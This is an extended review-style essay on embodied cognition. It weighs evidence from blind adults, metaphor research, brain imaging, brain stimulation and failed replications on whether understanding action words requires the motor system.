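Studies of people who have never seen can show how much people learn from language without the relevant experience. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour.

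The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour easier to put into words than shape or texture, so if blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, colour should have been among the things they knew best. Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that the blind volunteers mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. A blind person could work out, for instance, that a bat has the skin texture of a mammal but is shaped more like a bird.

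Children may learn what justice means in a similar way. Few parents define the word, but children hear a lot about promises, punishments and whose turn it is, and they could infer much of the concept from how these are related. The comparison is imperfect because the blind volunteers did not depend on language alone. They could have stroked a dog or held a feather, and so had experience of fur and shape to reason from.

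Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, studied how the brain stores knowledge of object colours. They found that a region towards the front of the left temporal lobe supported this knowledge in both sighted people and people blind from birth or early life, while other regions supported it only in the sighted. They concluded that the brain holds such knowledge in at least two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language and reasoning.

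Blind people's knowledge of color is hard for strong embodiment to explain. A blind person can know that bananas are yellow without being able to simulate seeing yellow, and sighted people seem to store the same kind of knowledge alongside what they have seen. A defender could say that blind people only partly understand "yellow". That is plausible for a word so closely tied to an experience, but less so for "justice". Nobody has ever seen justice, so no group has fuller sensory access to it, and knowledge from language and reasoning might be most of what anyone has.

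### The career of a metaphor

The psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner thought that people process a metaphor differently as it becomes familiar, an idea known as the career of metaphor. People understand a new metaphor by comparing two things and finding what they have in common. If the same comparison proves useful for several subjects, people store the common element as an additional meaning of the word. They can then place new things in the category that the word now names, without needing to make the comparison.

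In experiments published in 2005, people preferred to express a new comparison as a simile, such as "an obsession is like a tumor". After reading several similar sentences ("doubt is like a tumor", "a grudge is like a tumor"), they became more willing to accept "an obsession is a tumor". This suggests they had started to treat "tumor" as the name of a category of harmful, growing things.

Jamrozik, McQuire and colleagues (2016), in *Metaphor*, used this idea to explain how people get from bodily experience to abstract thought. In their example, "negotiation is a muscle", a reader compares the two and notices that both get stronger with training. If the reader later meets "reading is a muscle" and "concentration is a muscle", they may store a new sense of "muscle" as something that improves with practice, since all the comparisons used that relation. The new sense loses the look and feel of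 a muscle, which none of the comparisons needed. Jamrozik and colleagues call this loss sensorimotor shedding.

Verbs can change in the same way. "Gallop" describes a horse's gait in which all four legs are off the ground at one point in the stride. After enough phrases like "emails galloped into her phone," the verb could also come to mean entering quickly and dramatically, with some of the speed but none of the leg movements.

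Jamrozik and colleagues suggest that a learner begins with a rough placeholder for an abstract word such as justice, based on whatever the context reveals, and fills it in with the help of several metaphors. Justice might be a balance in one metaphor and a debt in another. The concept keeps what the metaphors have in common but loses most of the physical detail, because scales and money don't look alike. The learner can then think about justice without returning to either metaphor. Lakoff, by contrast, holds that the concrete domain continues to structure the abstract one. Jamrozik and colleagues don't claim to know how the placeholder arises.

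They also explain how "exploded" came to have its angry sense, which Barsalou did not. Many other words have changed in similar ways. "Sanctuary" appears in English writing in 1340 meaning a holy building, and by 1685 writers were also using it for any safe place.

None of this shows directly that sensory detail disappears. A change in preference from "is like" to "is" shows that people have stopped making an explicit comparison, but the stored category could still have some sensory content. An experiment by Sam Glucksberg and colleagues provides more direct evidence. People who had just read "my lawyer is a shark" took longer to confirm that sharks are good swimmers than people who had read a literal sentence about sharks. The metaphor seems to have made the irrelevant facts about sharks harder to access. But this happened within moments, so it may show temporary suppression, and it is little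 evidence of what a word permanently loses over years of use. Jamrozik and colleagues rely more on brain-imaging comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar metaphors.

### Shedding or selection

In *Are metaphors embodied?*, Desai (2021) rejected the idea that a word has a deep, relational meaning that remains when its sensory features are removed. He argued that relations hold between things, so a relation between sensory or motor features is itself sensory or motor. In his view, a metaphor emphasises some features and can reduce the level of detail, but never removes the features altogether.

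Desai compared "Problems galloped into their marriage" with "Problems seeped into their marriage". In the first, the trouble arrives suddenly, and in the second it comes on slowly and quietly. Readers notice the difference because the verbs still carry information about how things move. He thought that even "kick the bucket" keeps some of the quickness of a kick.

The example shows that figurative verbs keep more than a bare relation. It is weaker as an objection to Jamrozik and colleagues, who had already said that "gallop" keeps some of its speed and that features survive if they recur in the metaphors. It also doesn't show how the remaining meaning is represented. When a reader understands that galloping problems come on fast, the brain may be partly re-running fast movement, or "fast" may have become part of an abstract definition.

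The two views differ more clearly over new senses of words like "muscle". Jamrozik and colleagues can allow such a sense to become almost free of sensory content, so that someone could use it without the brain's sensory or motor systems. Desai has to find some feature that survives, perhaps a feeling of effort or growing strength. If any faint association counts, his position is hard to refute. To make it testable, he would need to say in advance which feature a familiar metaphor keeps.

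*The unity of sense and mind* raises a different question about metaphors such as "time is a thief": where did listeners get the abstract idea of taking? They use this idea when they focus on the fact that time takes things from us and ignore the thief's mask and bag of stolen goods. Embodiment theorists answer that the idea came from physical experience. Jamrozik and colleagues would agree, but this claim is about how people acquire the idea, not how they use it.

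### Which accounts are compatible

Several of these theories overlap so much that they differ mostly in emphasis. Barsalou's situations already include mental states such as feelings, so his account can include the emotional one. He and his colleagues later proposed that understanding involves a constant interaction between language and simulated situations, which brings his view close to Borghi's. Dove also describes a computer model by Mark Andrews, Vigliocco and David Vinson that learned from both people's descriptions of experience and the patterns of which words appear together in text. It matched human behaviour on several tasks better than models that used only one of these sources. This shows that each source adds information, but an amodal system could store both kinds.

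Different words may also need different mixtures. *Consensus Paper* argues that simply dividing words into concrete and abstract is misleading. In one set of ratings it describes, "silver" and "beret" were about as concrete as "lawyer" and "teammate", although metals and hats are supposed to be concrete categories, while professions and social relationships are supposed to be abstract. "Grief" may owe a lot to feeling, "multiplication" to instruction and "justice" to all of these. The weak version of conceptual metaphor theory, in which metaphors only influence concepts that have their own structure, would fit easily into such a mixed account, and Desai thinks the brain-imaging evidence favours it.

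The strong version of metaphor theory is incompatible with the other accounts. If people can learn what anger or justice is from situations, feelings or conversation, then they don't understand these things only through metaphors of liquids or scales. Barsalou has a better argument than the strong metaphor theorists, since a metaphor needs a target that already has some content.

Simulation theorists and Dove also disagree about what words do. Barsalou argued in 1999 that a word mainly prompts a simulation, which carries the meaning, whereas Dove thinks language itself carries some of the meaning. The evidence from people born blind favours Dove on colour, but nobody can compare people who have perceived justice with people who haven't. A closer test would be whether a patient who had lost most of their language could still tell, from pictures or films, if one person had treated another fairly.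 Barsalou's theory allows for this. If understanding justice depended mainly on language, as Borghi's and Dove's theories both suggest it might, the patient should struggle with these judgements more than with judgements about cats and cups.

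## Whether literal action words engage the motor system

The body map makes literal action words such as "kick" and "pick" a good first test of simulation. Pulvermüller (2005), in *Brain mechanisms linking language and action*, asked whether understanding these words activates the motor system "specifically, rapidly and automatically". A response is specific if it occurs in the area for the body part that performs the action, rapid if it comes early enough to contribute to understanding, and automatic if it occurs whatever the reader is trying to do. Early experiments seemed to support all three, but the case for an automatic response has become much weaker.

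### "Lick", "pick" and "kick" in the scanner

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004), reported in *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*. Fourteen right-handed English speakers silently read single words in an fMRI scanner, one every two and a half seconds. Fifty words named actions of the face, 50 of the arm and 50 of the leg, and the three sets had similar length, frequency and imageability. Another 150 words helped disguise the theme, and rows of hash marks provided a baseline. Afterwards, the volunteers moved their tongue, a foot or an index finger when instructed, so that the researchers could see which brain areas controlled these movements. This localiser task came last so that it wouldn't make people think about movement while they read.

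Arm words activated part of the left primary motor cortex that finger movements also activated. Leg words activated some of the same areas near the top of the brain as foot movements. Face words activated premotor cortex close to the tongue's area but did not overlap with it. Hauk and colleagues attributed this to words such as "bite" and "chew", which involve the jaw more than the tongue. In a separate survey, eight people rated the tongue's involvement in the face words at only 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the hand's involvement in the arm words. The movement task had not included jaw movements because they would have disturbed the scans.

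The volunteers did not know the purpose of the experiment, and the researchers had told them not to move. But half of the words named bodily actions, and the volunteers had nothing to do except read, so some may have noticed the theme and pictured the movements. The comparison between the three kinds of word is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Hauk and colleagues made it in brain areas they had selected, using the same data, for responding to one kind of word. Selecting areas this way tends to exaggerate the differences. The overlap with real movements is better evidence because the localiser data were separate.

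Hauk and colleagues concluded that the brain has no single "meaning center". Their results don't establish this, because the motor activity could be a side effect of processing in such a center.

### Hearing about actions

The following year, *Listening to action-related sentences activates fronto-parietal motor circuits* (Tettamanti, Buccino and colleagues, 2005) tested whole sentences. Volunteers listened to descriptions of actions performed with the mouth, hand or leg, and to abstract sentences with similar grammar. The action sentences activated a left-hemisphere network more than the abstract sentences did. This network included Broca's area (important for language), the parts of premotor cortex that control the actions described, and areas in the parietal and temporal lobes.

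*Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing* points out that the body map appeared in premotor cortex but not in primary motor cortex. This fits Gallese and Lakoff's idea that premotor cortex can work without primary motor cortex during understanding. By Casasanto's standard, the premotor activity is still evidence for simulation. The parietal and temporal activity is weaker evidence, even though *Grasping language*, a 2010 review, reports that hand and leg sentences activated different parts of the parietal lobe.

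Abstract sentences are an imperfect comparison because they are usually harder to picture. But imageability alone wouldn't explain why hand and leg sentences activated different parts of the brain. *Grasping language* describes the evidence for a body map in premotor cortex as strong and drawn from several techniques.

### The first 400 milliseconds

Neither experiment could show whether the motor activity came early enough to help with understanding, because fMRI is too slow. Motor activity that starts after 400 milliseconds comes too late to contribute to a reader's first understanding of a word. This usual cutoff comes from the N400, an EEG signal that grows larger when a word fits badly with what came before. The N400 starts to emerge at about 250 milliseconds, according to *Spatiotemporal Dynamics in Prespeech Semantic Category Decoding* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026).

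*Dynamics of language grounding* describes a stricter limit of about 200 milliseconds, based on how fast signals travel in the brain. The brain first processes a word's sound or appearance between about 20 and 90 milliseconds. It begins to recognise the word at about 100 milliseconds, and signals take another 10 to 50 milliseconds to reach distant areas. The earliest effects of meaning appear between 120 and 200 milliseconds.

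MEG studies have repeatedly found motor responses to action words within this stricter limit, between about 80 and 200 milliseconds. In one study, activity in the motor area for the body part matching the word rose about 80 milliseconds after listeners had heard enough to identify the word. Activity in the areas for other body parts fell, most sharply at about 120 milliseconds. This fall makes it less likely that the words just made people more alert or readier to move, because that should have affected all the areas alike.

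Early responses also occur in a second language. In *Processing L2 action verbs shares the same mechanisms for processing L1 items* (2025), researchers used MEG to measure the beta rhythm, which weakens when people move or prepare to move. Between 150 and 350 milliseconds after a verb appeared, the rhythm weakened more for foot verbs than for hand verbs. The researchers measured it across the precentral gyrus, the ridge of cortex that contains the whole body map, so they did not show that foot verbs activated the foot area specifically.

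An early difference between the brain's responses to action words and other words may also arise outside motor cortex. In a 2019 EEG experiment, *Dissociable electrophysiological correlates of semantic access of motor and non-motor concepts*, responses to motor and non-motor verbs diverged at about the same time as in an earlier Dutch study that had traced the difference to motor cortex. But when the researchers estimated the source of their own effect, the statistical evidence favoured no difference in the motor areas. This result isn't decisive, because EEG locates brain activity only roughly.

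Other effects come much later. *Dynamics of language grounding* describes EEG differences between action and sensory words at about 500 milliseconds, and differences at 300 and 500 milliseconds when researchers tested the motor cortex with magnetic pulses. The review concludes that motor responses can be part of the initial understanding or follow from it, perhaps depending on the word and the task. This seems fair, although even the early activity could have spread from an amodal concept.

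### Activity in the wrong places

Experiments since 2004 have not always found the body map. *Action/Verb processing*, a 2014 review, reports that leg verbs mostly activated areas near the foot's patch, as expected, but that activity for hand and leg verbs overlapped. Verbs for actions of the same body part could also differ. "Hit" activated upper motor areas, while "cut" activated premotor areas nearer the middle of the brain, possibly because cutting usually involves a tool and more planning. The body part is therefore only one factor that could determine where a verb causes activity.

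Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Action Verb Meanings Across Cortical Networks with Representational Similarity Analysis*, looked for a body map in 32 Cantonese speakers, who decided whether written Chinese items were real words. Each item contained a component that suggested the hand, the foot, the mouth or no action. No brain region separated the three body parts as a strict map would. Brain activity patterns mainly reflected whether the item was a real word. They differed more weakly between body parts in visual cortex, the left hemisphere's language areas and the right somatosensory cortex. Words in the same group shared part of their written form, which might explain the effect in visual cortex.

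Bedny and Caramazza have argued that people understand "run" using brain systems that aren't tied to any sense or to movement. They emphasise a region on the side of the temporal lobe, towards the back, that responds strongly to verbs. Bedny and colleagues found that this region was no more active for verbs involving a lot of motion, such as "jump", than for verbs describing states of mind. This counts against the idea that the region replays the sight of running, which a simulation theorist might suggest because it is close to areas that process visible motion.

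*Dissociation between Semantic Representations for Motion and Action Verbs* criticises this comparison. The low-motion verbs did not include motionless actions, such as "holding", and the high-motion verbs also named deliberate actions. A cleaner test would include motion without an agent, such as "crumbling" or "flowing". The experiment is therefore better evidence against one explanation of the temporal activity than for a complete theory of what verbs mean.

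*Action Concepts in the Brain* (Watson, Cardillo and colleagues, 2013) is a meta-analysis of whether action concepts more consistently engage the brain areas for seeing motion or those for moving. Activity clustered in or near the visual motion areas but not in motor or premotor cortex. This is a serious problem for the claim that motor activity is a regular part of understanding actions. The result is less conclusive about the body map, because this kind of meta-analysis looks for places where many studies agree. If "lick", "pick" and "kick" activate three different patches, pooling them could hide a real effect.

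### Silent speech and mental pictures

Some motor activity during reading probably comes from saying the words silently. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from tiny electrodes in the precentral gyrus of four people with paralysis. In three of them, the researchers could use activity in a speech area at the lower end of the gyrus to identify which of seven words the person was trying to say, imagining, hearing or silently reading. One participant's words were easier to identify during listening (92% correct) than during attempts to say them aloud (80%).

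People also used inner speech without being told to. When one participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows, activity in the speech area reflected the arrows' directions. This did not happen when the same participant memorised a drawing made of lines, a task that probably required no words.

These results add to the earlier reason for distrusting activity in the mouth area as evidence about "lick", but they cast less doubt on the findings on hands and feet. One participant also had electrodes in the hand area, and the researchers could not identify the seven words from its activity in any of the conditions. They had chosen the words for their different sounds, not for any connection with actions, so the experiment does not show how the hand area responds to "pick".

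Deliberate imagery is harder to rule out. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* (2026) reports activity near the motor and touch areas for nouns but not for verbs, and suggests that people were imagining movements, perhaps including speech movements. Nouns such as "cup" can also bring actions to mind, so the result is compatible with simulation. But a theory based on action verbs would have predicted activity for verbs too.

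### How the task changes the result

If the motor response were automatic, it should appear in any task that involves reading an action word. *Task-Dependent Recruitment of Modality-Specific and Multimodal Regions during Conceptual Processing* (2020) tested this with fMRI, using words with strong and weak links to actions. When volunteers decided whether something was a real word, the strongly linked words produced no extra activity in motor areas, even at a more lenient statistical threshold. They also produced no reliable extra activity when volunteers judged a word's connection with sounds. But when volunteers judged its connection with actions, the strongly linked words activated a wide network, much of which overlapped with the areas used for real movements, including premotor cortex.

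The sound task is the most informative because it requires people to understand what the word means, whereas recognising a real word does not. People apparently understood the words with little or no help from the motor system. In the action task, however, the question itself may have encouraged them to imagine moving.

Results from other experiments also depend on the task. *Processing of Action and Sound Verbs in Context* (2019) found more activity for action verbs than for sound verbs only when the task drew attention to this difference, and the extra activity was in the temporal lobe. *Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub* (2025) found only a marginal difference in activity between bodily and abstract verbs when volunteers classified verbs by their grammar, again in the temporal lobe. Across many imaging studies, premotor activity is more common when the task requires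 people to think about the action.

*At the Mercy of Strategies*, however, describes an EEG study in which action verbs increased activity near the matching part of the motor map while people were only deciding whether each word was real. Another study found a similar response while people did a distracting task. A brief early response could occur in many tasks without changing blood flow enough for fMRI to detect it. That would reconcile some of the results, but it remains a guess until researchers use EEG and fMRI with the same words and tasks.

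The same review reports that simple verbs with motor meanings activated the sensorimotor area, but longer verbs built on a motor stem, such as "comprehend", did not. A motor stem within a longer verb is apparently not enough to engage the motor system.

The speaker's purpose also affects the motor response. *Theory of Mind and the brain substrates of direct and indirect communicative action understanding* (2025) reports that motor cortex responds more strongly when someone requests an object than when they name it, and that the difference appears at about 150 milliseconds. The listener may be preparing to pick up the object and hand it over. This weakens the argument from timing, because even very early motor activity can reflect what the listener might do next and not just what the word means.

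*Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions* (2020) proposes that people use these brain areas to model the situation described, rather than to understand the individual words. This would explain why context has such a large effect. Simulation would still have an important role, since people usually read to find out about a situation, but someone could know what "kick" means without simulating a kick.

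Kemmerer's comparison with colour words can still defend weak embodiment against these results, but not the claim that understanding always requires the motor system.

### Decoding studies from 2026

Newer studies often use decoding, in which a computer program learns to identify what a person is reading or doing from patterns of brain activity. Decoding can reveal differences in these patterns even when the overall amount of activity is the same.

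Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment hierarchy predicts neural decoding accuracy of Chinese word semantics from SEEG*, reported some of the strongest recent evidence for motor involvement. Nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, silently read 60 Chinese words ranging from strongly bodily ones, such as "grasp", to abstract ones, such as "understand". From the recordings, a program predicted the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent each word's meaning. The predictions were more accurate for bodily words (a similarity of 0.79 to the correct numbers) than for abstract words (0.55), and the difference appeared at 150 to 250 milliseconds. Without data from the electrodes in the sensorimotor areas and the insula, a region deeper in the brain, the similarity for bodily words fell to 0.51, while that for abstract words hardly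 changed.

The design makes this hard to interpret. Before each group of words, the patients saw a category label such as "hand". The words always appeared in the same order, from most bodily to most abstract. "Grasp" therefore came soon after the label and "understand" came last, so the label or the order might account for part of the advantage. The instructions to rehearse each word's meaning could also have encouraged imagery.

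Park and colleagues recorded brain activity with electrodes on the surface of the brain and used a program to distinguish words for body parts from other words. The program did best with activity from frontal, temporal and parietal areas outside motor cortex. This is only weak evidence against a motor contribution, because the name of a body part is not an action word.

Neuroscientists are also revising the map of the body in primary motor cortex. *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (Sadiq and Waugh, 2026) reports that the regions between the foot, hand and face areas were 3.4 times as active when people saw a cue to move as when they moved. Activity in primary motor cortex may therefore reflect general preparation for action, so researchers can't assume that it represents the movement of a particular body part.

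Shibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the left intraparietal sulcus in the comprehension of action intensity*, tested the more detailed prediction that if people understand "grip firmly" by re-running a firm grip, their brain activity should resemble that of a real one. In one task, 24 people squeezed their right hand hard or lightly. In another, they read Japanese sentences about gripping firmly or gently and judged how strong the grip was. The researchers could decode the force of a real grip from primary motor cortex, premotor cortex, the touch area and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. In the main analysis, they could decode the force described in a sentence only from the intraparietal sulcus.

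They then trained the program on real grips and tested it on sentences, and vice versa. In the main analysis, this did not work reliably in any of the four areas. When they used a smaller region, it worked in the intraparietal sulcus, and in premotor cortex in one direction. The group was too small to rule out weak effects in primary motor cortex. Still, the task should have favored strong embodiment, because it required people to think about exactly the detail that the motor system controls. The intraparietal sulcus also helps with judging numbers and other quantities, so a person reading "grip gently" may be using a general sense of amount rather than simulating a light grip.

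## Whether understanding action words needs the motor system

Motor areas often become active when people read action words such as "kick", but this activity might follow from understanding the word without contributing to it. To look for a causal role, researchers have stimulated the motor system, kept it busy with another task, and tested people who have lost control of their movements or were born without hands. The early experiments mostly favoured simulation, but most of the larger ones since 2021 have found no effect.

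### Stimulating the hand and leg areas

For *Functional links between motor and language systems*, Pulvermüller, Hauk and colleagues (2005) applied TMS to the hand or leg area of the left motor cortex while 12 right-handed volunteers decided whether strings of letters were real words (a lexical decision task). When the pulses were over the hand area, the volunteers responded faster to words for arm and hand actions, such as "pick", than to words for leg actions, such as "kick". They responded faster to the leg words when the pulses were over the leg area.

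A general effect of the pulses, such as making people more alert, wouldn't explain why the two areas favoured different words. But the blog Talking Brains (2008) set out a simple alternative to simulation. Suppose one group of neurons holds the concept of kicking, and another, in motor cortex, holds the program for moving the leg. If the two groups are connected, a pulse that excites the second will also partly activate the first, and the reader will recognise "kick" sooner. The concept could still be amodal. Casasanto, who supports simulation, also finds the results hard to interpret.

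Impaired understanding would be stronger evidence that action words need the motor system. If a concept is stored outside the motor system and doesn't depend on it, people should still be able to use the concept when the motor system is less active. In *A functional role for the motor system in language understanding*, Willems, Labruna and colleagues (2011) used theta-burst stimulation, rapid bursts of magnetic pulses that usually suppress activity for some time afterwards. They applied it to the left or right premotor hand area of 20 right-handed volunteers, who then did a lexical decision task. The volunteers responded faster to hand verbs such as "throw" after stimulation on the left than on the right, but the side made no difference for verbs such as "earn".

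Simulation theory correctly predicted that the left side of the brain would matter, because it controls the hand that right-handers throw with. But suppressing a simulation should have made people slower. The experiment also compared the two sides only with each other, so it doesn't show whether stimulating the left sped people up or stimulating the right slowed them down.

Gijssels, Ivry and Casasanto (2018), in *tDCS to premotor cortex changes action verb understanding*, tested a possible explanation. When people read "throw", the brain may block the throwing movement, and suppressing premotor cortex might strengthen this block, making it easier to press a button instead. If so, suppressing left premotor cortex should improve performance on hand verbs, and exciting it should worsen it.

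The researchers passed a weak current between electrodes over the two premotor hand areas for 20 minutes, and analysed data from 71 right-handed people. One arrangement of the electrodes should suppress the left side and excite the right, and the other should do the reverse. The volunteers then judged one-handed action verbs, abstract verbs such as "tempt" and invented words such as "frinckle", answering sometimes with the left hand and sometimes with the right. After the left side was suppressed, they tended to judge the action verbs more accurately with the right hand than with the left. After it was excited, they tended to be more accurate with the left hand. Abstract verbs showed no such pattern.

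The evidence for this is thin. The pattern for hand verbs became significant only when the researchers looked separately at the words that had caused more errors, which they hadn't planned to do. Even then, the difference between the hands wasn't significant in either group on its own. Willems and colleagues had found a change in speed, but in this study only accuracy changed.

If this explanation is right, and premotor cortex helps to settle a conflict between throwing and pressing a button, stimulating it may affect how people respond to a verb they have already understood, rather than how they understand it. Gijssels and colleagues also suggested that "throw" initially prompts both an overhand and an underhand simulation, which compete until one wins. Suppressing premotor cortex might weaken this competition. That would be an effect on meaning, but the results fit both explanations.

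Other experiments have produced conflicting results. According to *Demonstrating the causal role of the motor and the inhibitory neural networks*, some researchers made people worse at understanding action words by disturbing primary motor cortex, while others made them better by disturbing premotor cortex. The difference between the two areas doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Valentina Niccolai and colleagues found that suppressing primary motor cortex sped up judgements about action verbs, though only in the volunteers who were processing the meanings most deeply.

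### What the stimulation studies add up to

Solana and Santiago (2022) analysed the results of this mixed literature together in *Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension stand on solid ground?* They found 43 published studies that had used TMS or tDCS on motor areas to test the understanding of action language, and the conclusions of 40 favoured embodiment.

Solana and Santiago used a p-curve, which shows how the significant p-values from a set of studies are distributed. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If an effect doesn't exist, all p-values are equally likely, so there should be about as many between 0.04 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01. If the effect is real, very small p-values should be the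 most common. If researchers tried one analysis after another until something came out significant, the values may bunch just below 0.05. Because the p-curve ignores results that weren't significant, it works even if researchers left many of those results unpublished.

Solana and Santiago looked for the statistical test of each study's main hypothesis, which gave them 32 significant p-values. At first, the distribution of these values had the shape expected of real effects, but the test for that shape was no longer significant when they removed the single most extreme value. The distribution also wasn't flat enough to suggest that most of the effects were false. They concluded that the evidence was still inconclusive after almost two decades of research.

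They also estimated the studies' power, the probability that an experiment will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The estimate for these studies was 29% in the main analysis and 25% in a second analysis that used alternative tests from some of the studies, though the margins of error were wide. Power was probably low partly because the studies were small, averaging about 23 people. Experiments with so little power should often miss a real effect, yet about 70% of the main tests were significant. This suggests that researchers selectively reported significant results.

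Low power doesn't mean most of the findings are false. All the effects could be real but hard to detect. Alternatively, half the studies might have had 55% power to detect real effects, while the other half tested effects that don't exist and had a 5% chance of reaching significance. Average power would be 30% either way, and the p-curve can't distinguish the two possibilities.

In a 2005 study of eight people, Giovanni Buccino and colleagues reported that sentences about hand and foot actions reduced the twitches that magnetic pulses produced in the matching muscles. When Claudia Gianelli and Riccardo Dalla Volta repeated the experiment with 21 people in 2015, hand sentences increased the twitches in the hand, and foot sentences had no effect on the foot. Both teams interpreted their results as support for embodiment. If an increase and a decrease both count as support, the theory's proponents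 need to specify in advance when to expect each.

About half of the 43 studies measured muscle twitches, which Casasanto doesn't accept as evidence that the motor system affects comprehension. The p-curve therefore covers more than the causal question. It shows that the published record as a whole is unreliable, but one of the 43 could still be a good experiment on comprehension.

A p-curve can overestimate power when the studies differ a lot, as these do. Solana and Santiago (2023), in *Worse than expected*, therefore reanalysed the same studies with a z-curve, which also includes non-significant results, and got lower estimates. Studies with significant results had an estimated average power of about 20%, so only about one in five should succeed if repeated exactly. The estimate was about 10% for all the studies researchers had carried out, including those with null results.

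The z-curve analysis also suggested that six to ten null results were missing for every significant one in print, although this estimate was very uncertain. Solana and Santiago doubted that more than 300 unpublished studies existed, since brain stimulation is expensive and difficult. They thought it more likely that researchers had tried several analyses and reported the ones that gave significant results. Many scientists considered this normal practice at the time.

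### A preregistered test of meaning

Researchers can prevent much of this by preregistering a study, which means publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Of the 43 studies, only the one by Gianelli and Dalla Volta was clearly preregistered.

*No support for a causal role of primary motor cortex in construing meaning* (Solana, Escámez and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered TMS experiment. It tested how people interpreted a sentence, rather than how fast they recognised a word. Volunteers read descriptions of actions, such as "turning off the light", and chose between a concrete interpretation ("flipping a switch") and an abstract one ("going to sleep"). Half of the actions involved the hands and half the feet.

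Beforehand, the volunteers received repeated magnetic pulses that suppress activity, either over the hand area of left primary motor cortex or over the top of the head as a control. If people use the hand area to simulate flipping a switch, suppressing it should make this detail less available and lead them to choose more abstract interpretations of hand actions. It didn't, and the data were over 30 times more probable if the pulses had no effect than if they had one.

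CIMCYC, the researchers' centre in Granada, reports that muscle recordings confirmed the pulses had suppressed motor cortex, and that the experiment could have detected a small effect. Both make a false negative less likely, so the null result is much more informative than one from a study with 12 or 20 people.

This result doesn't show that the motor system as a whole has no role, because the pulses targeted primary motor cortex, and premotor cortex might supply the necessary detail. People can also choose "flipping a switch" from general knowledge about lights, so the task may not have required a simulation. But the same objection would apply to most everyday reading, which also rarely requires the reader to know exactly how a hand moves.

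### Sentences about movement toward and away from the body

For many years, the best-known behavioural evidence for simulation was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak described in 2002. Volunteers judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand toward or away from their body. "Art handed you the pen" describes movement toward the reader, and "You handed Art the pen" describes movement away. If people simulate the movement in a sentence, they should find it easier to answer when their hand moves in the same direction. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, against an average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds.

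Several researchers reported similar effects, but Megan Papesh found no such effect in eight of nine experiments. Some of her experiments used displays that could have made people think of moving up and down instead of toward and away, but her last two experiments followed the original method closely and still showed no effect.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, reported a much larger test in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people and analysed data from 1,278 of them. The volunteers heard each sentence while holding down a key. If the sentence made sense, they released the key and pressed another one, nearer to their body or further away. The main measure was the time from the start of the sentence to the release of the first key.

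These are the average times for the native English speakers, in milliseconds:

| Sentence | Answer toward the body | Answer away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Toward ("Art handed you the pen") | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Away ("You handed Art the pen") | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The average response time was 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the sentence and the answer matched. The team had decided beforehand to treat any effect below 50 milliseconds, or 2.5% of the response time, as negligible. Their estimate was within about half a percent of zero. None of the 18 laboratories found a significant effect. Six of them tested people who spoke English as a second language, and their data were less reliable because participants made frequent errors on some sentences.

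Morey and colleagues pointed out that they had tested only one version of the experiment, and that other methods might still show a link between language and movement. They did not think their result refuted embodiment, but it removes a finding that both supporters and critics of simulation had treated as important evidence.

Even a reliable compatibility effect would have been little evidence that understanding needs the motor system. In these experiments, researchers measure how a sentence affects the movement that follows. Mahon and Caramazza's account also predicts such an effect, because activity could spread from an amodal concept of giving to the brain areas that move the arm. To show that the motor system plays a causal role in understanding, researchers need evidence that movement influences language.

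### Tapping a rhythm while remembering verbs

In 2013, Zubaida Shebani and Pulvermüller tested whether keeping the hands or feet busy interferes with memory for action verbs. Volunteers memorised short lists of verbs and recalled them six seconds later. In between, they tapped a complicated rhythm with either their hands or their feet. Tapping with the hands caused more errors with hand verbs, and tapping with the feet caused more errors with foot verbs. Casasanto considered this one of the few behavioural experiments to test simulation properly, because it is hard to see why a memory unconnected with movement should depend on which limbs are busy.

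Guillermo Montero-Melis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022, after publishing their plan. They tested 77 people, more than five times as many as the original study, and did not find the effect. Their data were about 91 times more likely if tapping had no selective effect on memory than if it had one.

The replication is strong evidence that people don't need the motor system to keep action verbs in mind for a few seconds. Like the original result, it is weaker evidence about whether they need it to understand those verbs, because people can remember "clap" by repeating its sound, and someone who remembers it by imagining clapping must already have understood it.

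Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2026), in *Action and abstraction*, used tapping to test meaning more directly. Across eight experiments, 880 volunteers tapped the rhythm with their hands or feet and chose between concrete and abstract interpretations, as in the TMS study. For instance, "scoring a goal in soccer" could mean "kicking a ball into a net" or "getting ahead on the scoreboard". The choice came either 15 seconds or a fifth of a second after the description.

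The first four experiments, with 90 people in each, all found that the effect of tapping depended on which limbs people moved, but the direction varied with the delay. After the long delay, people who tapped with their hands chose more abstract interpretations of hand actions than of foot actions, as the researchers had predicted, but after the short delay they chose more concrete ones. The researchers then preregistered four more experiments, with 120 to 140 people in each, and none found a significant effect.

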